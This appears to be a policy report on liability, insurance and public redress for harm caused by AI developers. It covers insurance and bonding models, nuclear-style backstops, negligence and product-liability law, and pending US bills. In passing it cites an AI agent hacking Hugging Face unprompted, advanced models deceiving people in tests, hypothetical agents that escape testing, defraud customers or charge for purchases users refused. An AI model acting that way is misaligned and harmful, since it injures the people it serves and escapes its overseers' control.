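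Victims will find it hard to pursue the new owner. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, meaning the buyer gets the business without its old debts. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that the eventual winner signed in November, when it was offering $10 million. The contract required a court order finding the buyer not liable for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale closed. The terms may have changed when the price rose.

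Protecting a buyer from claims against the company leaves more money for creditors, including injured people, because a buyer that inherited the claims would pay less. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's banker said legal and regulatory problems had put bidders off. But if the buyer doesn't inherit the claims, creditors have no one else to collect from when the sale money runs out.

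Some injured users may not learn about the bankruptcy in time. Character.ai argued that its 163 million users were not creditors, so it would notify them by blog post and an in-app link instead of by mail (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). Users whose injuries appear years later would have particular trouble, as people harmed by drugs and asbestos often have.

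### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release a risky model. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this rule keeps out the people who would be least careful, because they have the least to lose. It also keeps out some whose activity is worthwhile, so the best requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm. If the agents in case D were worth $2 billion a year, society would gain $1.2 billion from them even without the new controls. A $20 billion asset requirement would eliminate that gain unless the developer could raise another $15 billion.

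Shavell's model concerns individuals, who can't easily acquire more assets. Companies can raise money from investors, and he cites earlier research in which an asset requirement leads owners to put more capital into a firm, which then takes more care. The government would still have to count only assets that would keep their value after a disaster, since the developer's software and reputation might be worth very little by then.

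Compulsory insurance can cover the harm without requiring the developer to own the full amount. It can also make the developer more careful if premiums reflect its precautions. In one of Shavell's examples, an uninsured person with $100,000 of assets reduces their expected loss by $100 if they lower the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the same person has $500,000 of insurance and the insurer observes the improvement, the premium falls by $500.

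In case D, $15 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $5 billion would be just enough to make the controls worth their $200 million cost. Adopting them would cut the developer's premium by $150 million and the expected loss of its own assets by $50 million. Victims would also recover 50% of their losses instead of 12.5%.

If the insurer can't tell whether the developer has adopted the controls, adopting them doesn't lower the premium, so the developer again declines to. If the policy covered the full $40 billion, the developer would save nothing by adopting them, because the insurer would pay for all the harm. Insurance that victims can rely on may then leave the developer less careful than it was without insurance. Cohen and Dehejia found this moral hazard among newly insured drivers. Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, an asset requirement may be better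 than compulsory insurance, although it does less for victims if they are paid only from the firm's own funds.

### Oil drillers and parent companies

Texas provides some of the best evidence on financial requirements. Drillers there have to plug wells they are finished with, but small companies often went bankrupt and left the state to plug them. In 2001 Texas began phasing in a rule requiring drillers to post a bond or similar security. A driller typically pays a bonding company a yearly fee, and the bonding company pays the state if the driller fails to clean up.

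Judson Boomhower, an economist, studied the change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Small firms' environmental results improved substantially, and they produced less oil and gas. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production the small firms gave up. The production that ended altogether came mainly from expensive wells that were barely worth operating once a firm had to allow for environmental costs.

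This is strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care, and that a government can do something about it. The bonds probably worked partly because a bonding company, unlike an ordinary insurer, can demand its money back from the driller, so the driller's own assets are still at stake. But Texas had an easier task than an AI regulator would. Bonds ranged from about $25,000 to $250,000 for a company's wells, and bonding companies knew roughly what plugging a well costs. No one has comparable experience with the disaster in case D, and the bond would have to be tens of thousands of times larger.

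A similar problem arises when a large company puts a dangerous activity in a small subsidiary, which can go bankrupt while the parent keeps its money. Pat Akey and Ian Appel measured the effect in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), using a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. The decision made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution, but only in parts of the country where lower courts had previously been stricter with parents. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% compared with others. These subsidiaries invested less in controlling pollution but did not produce more.

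Holding parent companies liable would therefore help if a company such as Alphabet moved its riskiest AI work into a separate firm with few assets. It would not help victims of an independent developer, who might instead sue a richer business partner. Garcia's lawsuit also named Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a 2024 deal worth $2.7 billion. In 2025 a judge allowed her claims against Google to proceed. But investors and partners are usually not liable for harm they did not help to cause, and a rule that made them all liable would discourage investment in small developers, including careful ones.

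### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the expected harm of a disaster before it happens, while they still have the money. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large for anyone to pay for or insure.

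Suppose the weakness behind case D also causes smaller accidents. Each does $50 million of damage, and the chance of one each year is 20%, which the same controls would cut to 10%. Without the controls, the disaster has an expected cost of $700 million a year that the developer would never pay (2% of the $35 billion it couldn't cover). Because the smaller accidents happen once every five years on average, a court would have to add $3.5 billion to each award to recover that cost. The controls would then save the developer $405 million a year, so it would adopt them. A developer worth $5 billion could only just afford the award.

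US courts could not currently add $3.5 billion in punitive damages. Most require malice or reckless behaviour for such damages, a condition that Weil would drop for these cases. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation are likely to be constitutional, and $3.5 billion would be 70 times the compensation. At nine times, the court could add only $450 million. The controls would then save the developer $100 million a year, and it would decline to adopt them.

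Legislatures might relax the first rule, but courts would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is a harder problem. Weil's punitive damages therefore lack the main advantage he sees in ordinary liability, which is that courts needn't agree about the risk in advance. They also work only if smaller accidents with the same cause happen first. The break-in at Hugging Face, which did limited damage, may have been a warning of this kind, but lawyers could argue for years about how much risk of something worse it indicated.

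The proposal is also much better at deterring harm than at compensating victims. Unless a law directed the punitive damages into a fund, they would go to the victims of the small accident. If the disaster happened later, the developer would have less money to compensate the disaster's victims than if it had never paid those damages.

### When insurers make firms safer

An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a strong reason to prevent it, and may know more about safety than a court does. Legal scholars have long disputed whether these advantages outweigh moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews examples on both sides. Some insurers have audited their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have undercharged for dangerous risks to win business, encouraged customers to complete paperwork that protects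 them in court, or advised them to hide information.

Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential where other pressures on a firm are weakest. Insurers can add little where customers already punish a company for defects, but they can add more for rare catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. A firm may ignore such a catastrophe because it can't pay for it, is racing its competitors, expects a government rescue, or has founders who are too optimistic. All four reasons are plausible for AI developers. On this view, insurance would be more useful in case D than in case B.

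Insurers then have to get developers to take care. They can make the developer pay part of each loss, inspect its safety practices, refuse to cover dangerous models and charge careless firms more. These methods are hard to apply to AI. At a 2% yearly risk, an insurer would wait 50 years on average to see one disaster, and the models would have changed completely by then. It could not use past claims, as car insurers do, to learn whether the controls in case D halve the risk. It would have to rely on engineers' judgments, tests and reports of smaller incidents.

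Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to develop by itself. He recommends a narrow law requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay when another had a disaster, so they would all have reason to watch one another. A single insurer also could not lose business to a rival with lower standards. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns, because that company's money would come from the developer.

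Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although it did not fund the article. His proposal also has an obvious weakness, because a mutual owned by a few developers might be lenient with all of them. But a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would probably achieve less, because developers could meet it with cheap policies for routine losses and remain unable to pay for a catastrophe.

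### Which AI risks insurers exclude

Many insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove coverage for harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Depending on the version, an insurer can exclude bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI.

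These exclusions mainly affect deployers. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice and the hospital's insurer had adopted such a clause, the patient might have to rely on the hospital's own assets or sue the developer. Some specialist cover is available. Since 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed policies from Armilla, a Canadian company, that cover businesses' losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

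Developers' insurance appears to be far smaller than the potential losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the loss in case D.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can pay for thousands of separate accidents because only a few happen at once, but one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Higher premiums don't fully solve this problem, since an insurer could fail before collecting enough of them.

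### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power raised the same difficulty in the 1950s. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible loss. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which has since developed into a system of layers:

- **Private insurance.** The operator of each large power plant must buy $500 million of liability cover.
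- **Contributions from the industry.** If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs if needed. With about 95 reactors, this raises up to $15.8 billion.
- **Congress.** The law limits liability to the sum of these layers, about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress has promised to consider what else is needed to compensate the public, but it has not committed a fixed amount.

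The system has never faced a loss that large. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, all of it covered by the first layer of insurance. In 2024 Congress extended the Act until 2065.

The arrangement would clearly improve redress compared with case D, because a fund of $16.3 billion would pay victims 41 cents on the dollar instead of 12.5. But the money could be slow to arrive. Each operator need pay only about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full contributions would take more than six years.

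The industry layer also gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, as Trout's mutual would. After Three Mile Island, operators set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. But the layer depends on having many contributors. If five AI developers had to raise $15 billion between them, each would owe $3 billion for a rival's disaster. A fault in a technique they all used might also leave several facing claims at once.

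### Is a public backstop a subsidy?

The original Act included up to $500 million of government cover for each accident, and Congress later replaced it with the contributions from operators. Critics still call the liability limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay for cover above it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) that the benefit was worth less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Any such estimate depends heavily on the chance of a very rare accident, which would be even harder to estimate for AI.

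In case D, a free government guarantee for the $35 billion that the developer cannot pay would have an expected cost of $700 million a year. The guarantee would plainly subsidize the developer compared with a rule requiring full insurance. Under ordinary liability, however, bankruptcy already protects the developer from that part of the loss, so it would gain nothing directly. The guarantee would move the cost from victims to taxpayers, which would greatly improve redress but leave the developer's incentive to adopt the controls as weak as before, at $50 million a year.

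The guarantee would make safety worse if it also protected the developer's own $5 billion, either by capping the developer's liability below that amount or by rescuing the company. Trout calls the expectation of such help "charity hazard." The guarantee might also make customers less careful about relying on a single developer's agents, since the government would cover their losses.

A government could instead charge for the guarantee. At a fair price, the developer would pay $700 million a year without the controls and $350 million with them. Counting the smaller risk to its own assets, the developer would then save $400 million a year by using the controls. That equals the harm they prevent, so it would adopt them. The government would have to judge whether the controls worked, as a private insurer would, but it could survive a $35 billion loss that would bankrupt most insurers.

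## What developers owe under current and proposed law

Liability insurance pays only what a developer legally owes, and under current law developers owe little of the loss in cases A to D. Several US states have passed laws specifically for advanced AI, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and seldom give injured people a right to compensation.

### Negligence law today

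In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. A developer must take reasonable care, and anyone it injures can sue for compensation paid directly to them. Courts may also apply the stricter rules for defective products to AI models, but US state courts haven't clearly settled whether software is a product. Negligence covers some accidents that product law probably wouldn't, such as an agent escaping during internal testing, before anyone has bought it.

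A California law of 2025, AB 316, removed one possible defence. Defendants there can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

The main gap in negligence law is in the kinds of harm it covers. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress. Even if the developers were careless, they would probably owe nothing. The economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, and a similar rule limits claims for purely emotional injury.

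### Extending negligence to fraud and distress

Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. Fraud is the main example. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress would go too far, because developers might then be liable for retiring an old model that users had become attached to, as some were to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A general duty to avoid enabling fraud might let victims sue a programming teacher whose student became a fraudster.

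One argument for the proposal is that the developer made the agent and so is more closely connected to the fraud than the teacher is. Another is that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. Ramakrishnan accepts that these promises are an unusual basis for a lawsuit, because the victims may never have relied on them.

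Recent case law also offers some support. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had taken their money. They alleged that the bank knew, or should have known, that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers are in a similar position because researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests. However, the bank allegedly had warning signs about one particular employee. If some deception in tests were enough to create the duty, it could apply to almost every advanced model, and courts would have to decide how much deception makes a release careless.

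In case B, the developer's duty would depend largely on how the agent came to overcharge its users. If it charged them for purchases it knew they had refused, a human assistant who did the same would have committed theft, so the developer would owe a duty. If it misread a price, a human assistant who made the same mistake would not have committed a crime, so the duty might not apply. Ramakrishnan also suggests an alternative duty not to release models that violate people's clear expectations of safety. This would fit case B better, since users clearly expect an agent not to charge them $40 by mistake.

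Ramakrishnan's second proposal is a malfunction rule, which would make it easier for victims to prove their case. A victim normally has to show what the developer did wrong, which can require an expert on how it trained and tested the model. Many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Under the rule, a victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still side with the developer. Courts already allow something similar for accidents that usually result from negligence. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

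The malfunction rule would make a class action in case B much cheaper, because bank statements would show that the agent had malfunctioned. The rule wouldn't help in case C, where the victims' main problem is showing that the chatbot caused their injuries.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability may discourage developers from providing benefits that they can't charge for. But Ramakrishnan thinks that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose harm, because victims could use the findings against them. This is a serious problem when developers know far more about the risks than anyone else. Liability may still encourage developers to look for better precautions, as Weil argues, but they may prefer to do so without leaving a record of the danger. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate AI before it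 causes harm.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than US courts by classifying software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that it also covers software that customers use over the internet.

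Liability is strict in the sense that victims needn't show carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. They can claim for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
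- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes.

A person who suffers one of these harms can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as wages lost during an illness, but financial loss alone is not enough. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. The 2 million users in case B therefore get nothing under the directive.

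The directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. This presumption is stronger than Ramakrishnan's basic malfunction rule because the developer has to disprove the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can presume them.

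A 9.1% chance doesn't make causation likely, so that last presumption doesn't help most victims in case C. The disclosure rule might help if it led to the release of the chat logs that narrow the 1,100 victims to 180, because those 180 could probably prove causation. They would still have to establish that the chatbot was defective, for example because it gave dangerous advice that users could reasonably expect it not to give.

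The directive sets no limit on total damages, but this is little help to victims in case D, where the developer can't pay. The directive allows EU countries to set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable party is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue, but doesn't require them to.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring negligence claims under each country's own law. Such claims could have covered financial loss in countries such as France, where negligence law compensates it more readily. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a developer or deployer was at fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault led to the AI's output.

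This would have helped in case B, where the fault might be in the model, the shopping application or the connection to a retailer. But victims would still have had to prove that the output caused their loss, which the victims in case C can't do.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about whether to revive the proposal. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. The comparison is slightly misleading because the Product Liability Directive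 already covers fires and injuries. The directive leaves out people who lose only money or suffer discrimination.

### Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and, from 2028, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

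These laws cover a narrow group of harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property loss. The incident must also involve a danger listed in the law. Ramakrishnan cites the example of a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

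Case D clearly fits this description, but case B is far too small. The chatbot in case C injures 100 extra people a year, which is more than 50, but the injuries are separate and don't arise from one attack or loss of control. A developer could comply with SB 53 without looking for patterns of separate injuries like these.

Victims can't sue for damages under the California or New York law. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and the fines go to the state. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. In case D, even a $3 million fine is 1.5% of the $200 million a year that the safety controls would cost, so the developer wouldn't adopt them just to avoid the fines.

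The laws may have more effect through the information they produce. Regulators can warn other developers about an incident, and customers can avoid a developer whose plan is obviously weak. A published plan might also help a victim prove negligence if the developer failed to take a precaution it said it would take. Mandatory reporting partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will hide what they know.

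A narrower California law, SB 243, does let victims collect damages. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or emotional support, to take precautions such as having a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This minimum makes small claims worth bringing, but the total can far exceed the harm, as can California's penalties per violation.

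### The AI LEAD Act

Congress is considering several bills that would give victims new claims. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Developers would be liable for defective design, failing to warn of dangers, breaking an express promise about the product, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Individuals, groups of victims, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue in federal court.

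The bill would do more for case B than any existing law considered here. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, and the bill would void contract terms that waive users' rights, restrict where or how they can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. The developer could no longer use an arbitration clause to prevent a class action, as AT&T did when it faced claims of about $30.

If a developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, victims could sue the deployer for everything the developer would have owed. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. This should encourage businesses to buy AI from developers that can pay for accidents. But after a disaster like case D, a claim against the bankrupt developer would be worth very little, and a hospital that had bought a defective agent in good faith might have to pay for injuries it couldn't have prevented.

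### Liability for hacking by AI agents

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires proof that someone gained unauthorised access knowingly or intentionally. That is hard to prove when an AI agent hacks a computer without a human telling it to, as happened at Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former Justice Department official said he wouldn't look to the current law for charges in such cases. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, was more optimistic, arguing that after several incidents, developers can no longer say they didn't know their agents might do this.

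The same problem affects civil claims. If an agent repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it, the company may spend a great deal on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan says ordinary tort law doesn't let the company recover that money.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to fill the gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the bill's main terms. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Anyone operating an agent would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could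 bring cases.

"Reasonable safeguards" is essentially a negligence standard, but the criminal penalties could matter a great deal in case D. A developer with $5 billion can ignore most of a $40 billion loss because it couldn't pay it, but its executives would still have to take seriously the possibility of prison, which Murphy said they might face. Existing law also allows private claims for the cost of responding to a hack, generally once losses reach $5,000. If the bill kept that right and extended it to claims against developers, Hugging Face could recover its costs, and so could the hospitals and payment companies in case D. Patients and shops harmed indirectly would probably find it harder to recover their losses.

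It is unclear whether the bill can pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as a break with much of his party and the White House.

### The CLAIM Act draft and the Senate talks

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are people who had no dealings with the developer, such as the identity theft victims in Weil's example. The draft would not obviously help the users in case B who bought the agent from its developer, since they are customers.

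Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a separate bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

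A power to block a release doesn't depend on how much money the developer has, so it could prevent the disaster in case D even though the threat of lawsuits could not. But the bill's reported terms don't include a right for victims to sue, so victims might never be compensated under its duty of care. The bill would also override US state AI laws. If it overrode ordinary negligence claims too, victims could lose more than they gained.

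A House draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June makes the same trade-off. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop US states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

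### Proposals to limit developers' liability

Other legislators have tried to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work for clients. A developer would be immune from many lawsuits over the AI's errors if it published documents explaining the model's abilities, its limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

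The reasoning is that a doctor is trained, licensed and usually insured, and can check an AI system's advice before acting on it. Clear information from the developer would help her check it, and the developer would know in advance how to avoid being sued.

This works well if a careful doctor would notice the error. Suppose instead that the chatbot in case C were a tool for doctors. Each doctor would see only a few of the injured patients, and only someone with data from many hospitals could notice that injuries had risen from 1,000 to 1,100. A doctor who reasonably trusted the tool wouldn't be negligent and the developer would be immune, so an injured patient might have no one to sue even if she could prove causation. The requirement to publish known limitations wouldn't solve this, because a developer that never looked for the pattern would have nothing to publish.

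California State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a different exchange in SB 813. The spring 2025 version would have let state-approved private organisations certify that AI models met safety standards. Certified developers would have had a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. This resembles Ball's suggestion that developers might accept a regulator in return for limited liability.

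Certification could let specialist organisations update standards faster than legislators can, and developers might share more information about risks if doing so reduced their liability instead of increasing it. But certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to relax their standards, just as some insurers have undercharged for dangerous risks. In Shavell's combined model, liability also pushes dangerous firms to exceed the minimum standard, and a strong legal defence for certified developers would remove that incentive.

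If legislators want certificates to encourage safety, they could let juries consider a certificate as evidence of care without making it a defence. This would give developers less certainty, but victims could still win if the certifier had missed an obvious danger.

### Bessent's refusal to shield the labs

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of relieving AI companies of liability in September 2026. In a CNBC interview quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), he complained that people at the labs were warning of a 10% chance of human extinction while the labs asked the government to take over their liability. He said the government would not tell them "we absolve you of responsibility", and that they could slow down whenever they wanted. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face.

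A refusal like this should make developers less likely to count on a rescue, but only if they believe it. After a disaster on the scale of case D, a government would face great pressure to help hospitals and payment systems recover, and perhaps to keep the developer running if other businesses relied on it.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as does David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. But experts told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers or users are responsible for what AI agents do. Keeping responsibility with developers also doesn't help victims who have no claim under existing law, or whose claim is against a developer that has run out of money.

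### Which cases each rule reaches

The table covers the main rules and proposals. "Part of D" means that at least some victims would have a claim, but the developer's $5 billion would still limit what they could collect.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who can enforce it | Are victims paid? | Cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Take reasonable care | Injured people | Yes, mainly for injury and property damage | Part of D |
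| Ramakrishnan's wider negligence | Also avoid releasing agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs | Injured people | Yes, including some financial loss | Possibly B, part of D |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Pay for damage from defective products | Injured people | Yes, but not for purely financial loss | Part of D |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Publish plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, have audits | Mainly US state attorneys general | No | D, for prevention only |
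| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Pay for harm from defective AI systems | Injured people and attorneys general | Yes | B, part of D |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking | Attorneys general, perhaps also victims | Possibly | D, if agents cause it by hacking |
| Senate duty of care (under discussion) | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Federal government | Not under the reported terms | D, for prevention only |
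| CLAIM Act (draft) | Answer more claims from third parties | Injured third parties | Yes | Probably part of D |

Case C is missing from the last column because every rule that compensates victims still requires them to connect their injury to the product. Evidence disclosed under the EU's rule, or similar evidence in an American lawsuit, could help some of them do so, but none of these laws adopts proportional liability.

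Case A is missing from the table because the call-centre workers suffered a market loss rather than a wrong. A developer could obey every rule in the table, including those Congress has not passed, and still owe the workers nothing. Any compensation for the $600 million they lost would have to come from a public programme or from a tax or levy that doesn't depend on wrongdoing.

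## What it means for a government to owe redress

People who say that a government owes help to the call-centre workers in case A can mean four things. Some mean only that it has a moral responsibility. Others mean that it should set up a public programme, which lasts as long as the government funds it, or a statutory entitlement, which gives each worker a legal right to a payment. The strongest claim is that a constitution or human-rights treaty obliges the government to act and that a court can enforce the obligation.

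The difference matters most when the money or the political will runs out:

| Kind of duty | What a worker can do | If the money runs out | If the government changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Ask for help | She gets nothing | She gets nothing |
| Funded programme | Apply while it is open | It closes or pays less | It ends with the next budget |
| Statutory entitlement | Claim a set payment, in court if necessary | The government usually still owes her | The legislature can cut or repeal the benefit |
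| Constitutional or human-rights duty | Challenge the government and its laws in court | Courts may accept lack of money as an excuse | The duty remains, but the government may be slow to comply |

### Programmes and entitlements

Whether a government programme creates an entitlement can depend on a few words in the statute. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided that the US government "shall pay" health insurers part of certain losses. Congress later blocked the funds for these payments, and the insurers sued. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed them about $12 billion, because Congress had withheld the money without repealing the obligation. If the law had said only that the government may pay when funds are available, the insurers would have had no such claim.

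Even an entitlement lasts only as long as the statute that creates it. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for a Social Security pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). It reasoned that workers don't own their future benefits as they would an annuity, because the benefits depend on their record of earnings and not on how much tax they paid. Congress had also reserved the right to change or repeal any part of the programme, and the Constitution forbids only cuts that are patently arbitrary.

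The Court later applied the same rule to a law that reduced disability benefits for people who also received workers' compensation (reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 72-37*). A legislature could similarly reduce payments to displaced workers who had received severance pay.

The Court defended this flexibility by arguing that nobody can forecast economic conditions accurately, which is true of AI's economic effects. A promise of $30,000 per worker would cost $600 million if AI displaced 20,000 people and $60 billion if it displaced 2 million. But if the government can cut the benefit whenever its forecast is wrong, workers bear the risk that the benefit was supposed to cover.

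A constitution can protect a minimum payment from such cuts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2010 that everyone in need has a right to a decent subsistence, which parliament must calculate realistically. A displaced German worker would therefore always have something to live on, but the right doesn't cover a lost salary. Other constitutions allow for governments that are short of money. South Africa's promises access to housing only within the government's available resources. Irene Grootboom won a case about that promise in 2000 but was still living in a shack when she died eight years later.

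### Suing an American government for doing too little

The US Constitution offers much less to people harmed by a private company. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua. A caseworker visited the home and recorded the boy's injuries and her suspicions, but did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four years old, causing permanent brain damage.

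The Court held that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of life, liberty or property without due process of law, but it doesn't generally require the government to protect them from one another. The government does have to protect people such as prisoners, who can't look after themselves because it has confined them. The county didn't owe Joshua that protection, even though the social workers knew he was in danger and had said they would help.

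On this reasoning, officials who read every report about the chatbot in case C and did nothing would probably not have violated the patients' constitutional rights. But the Court suggested that Joshua might have a claim under Wisconsin's tort law, because the county had taken on the job of protecting him. Congress and the US states can also create stronger duties by statute.

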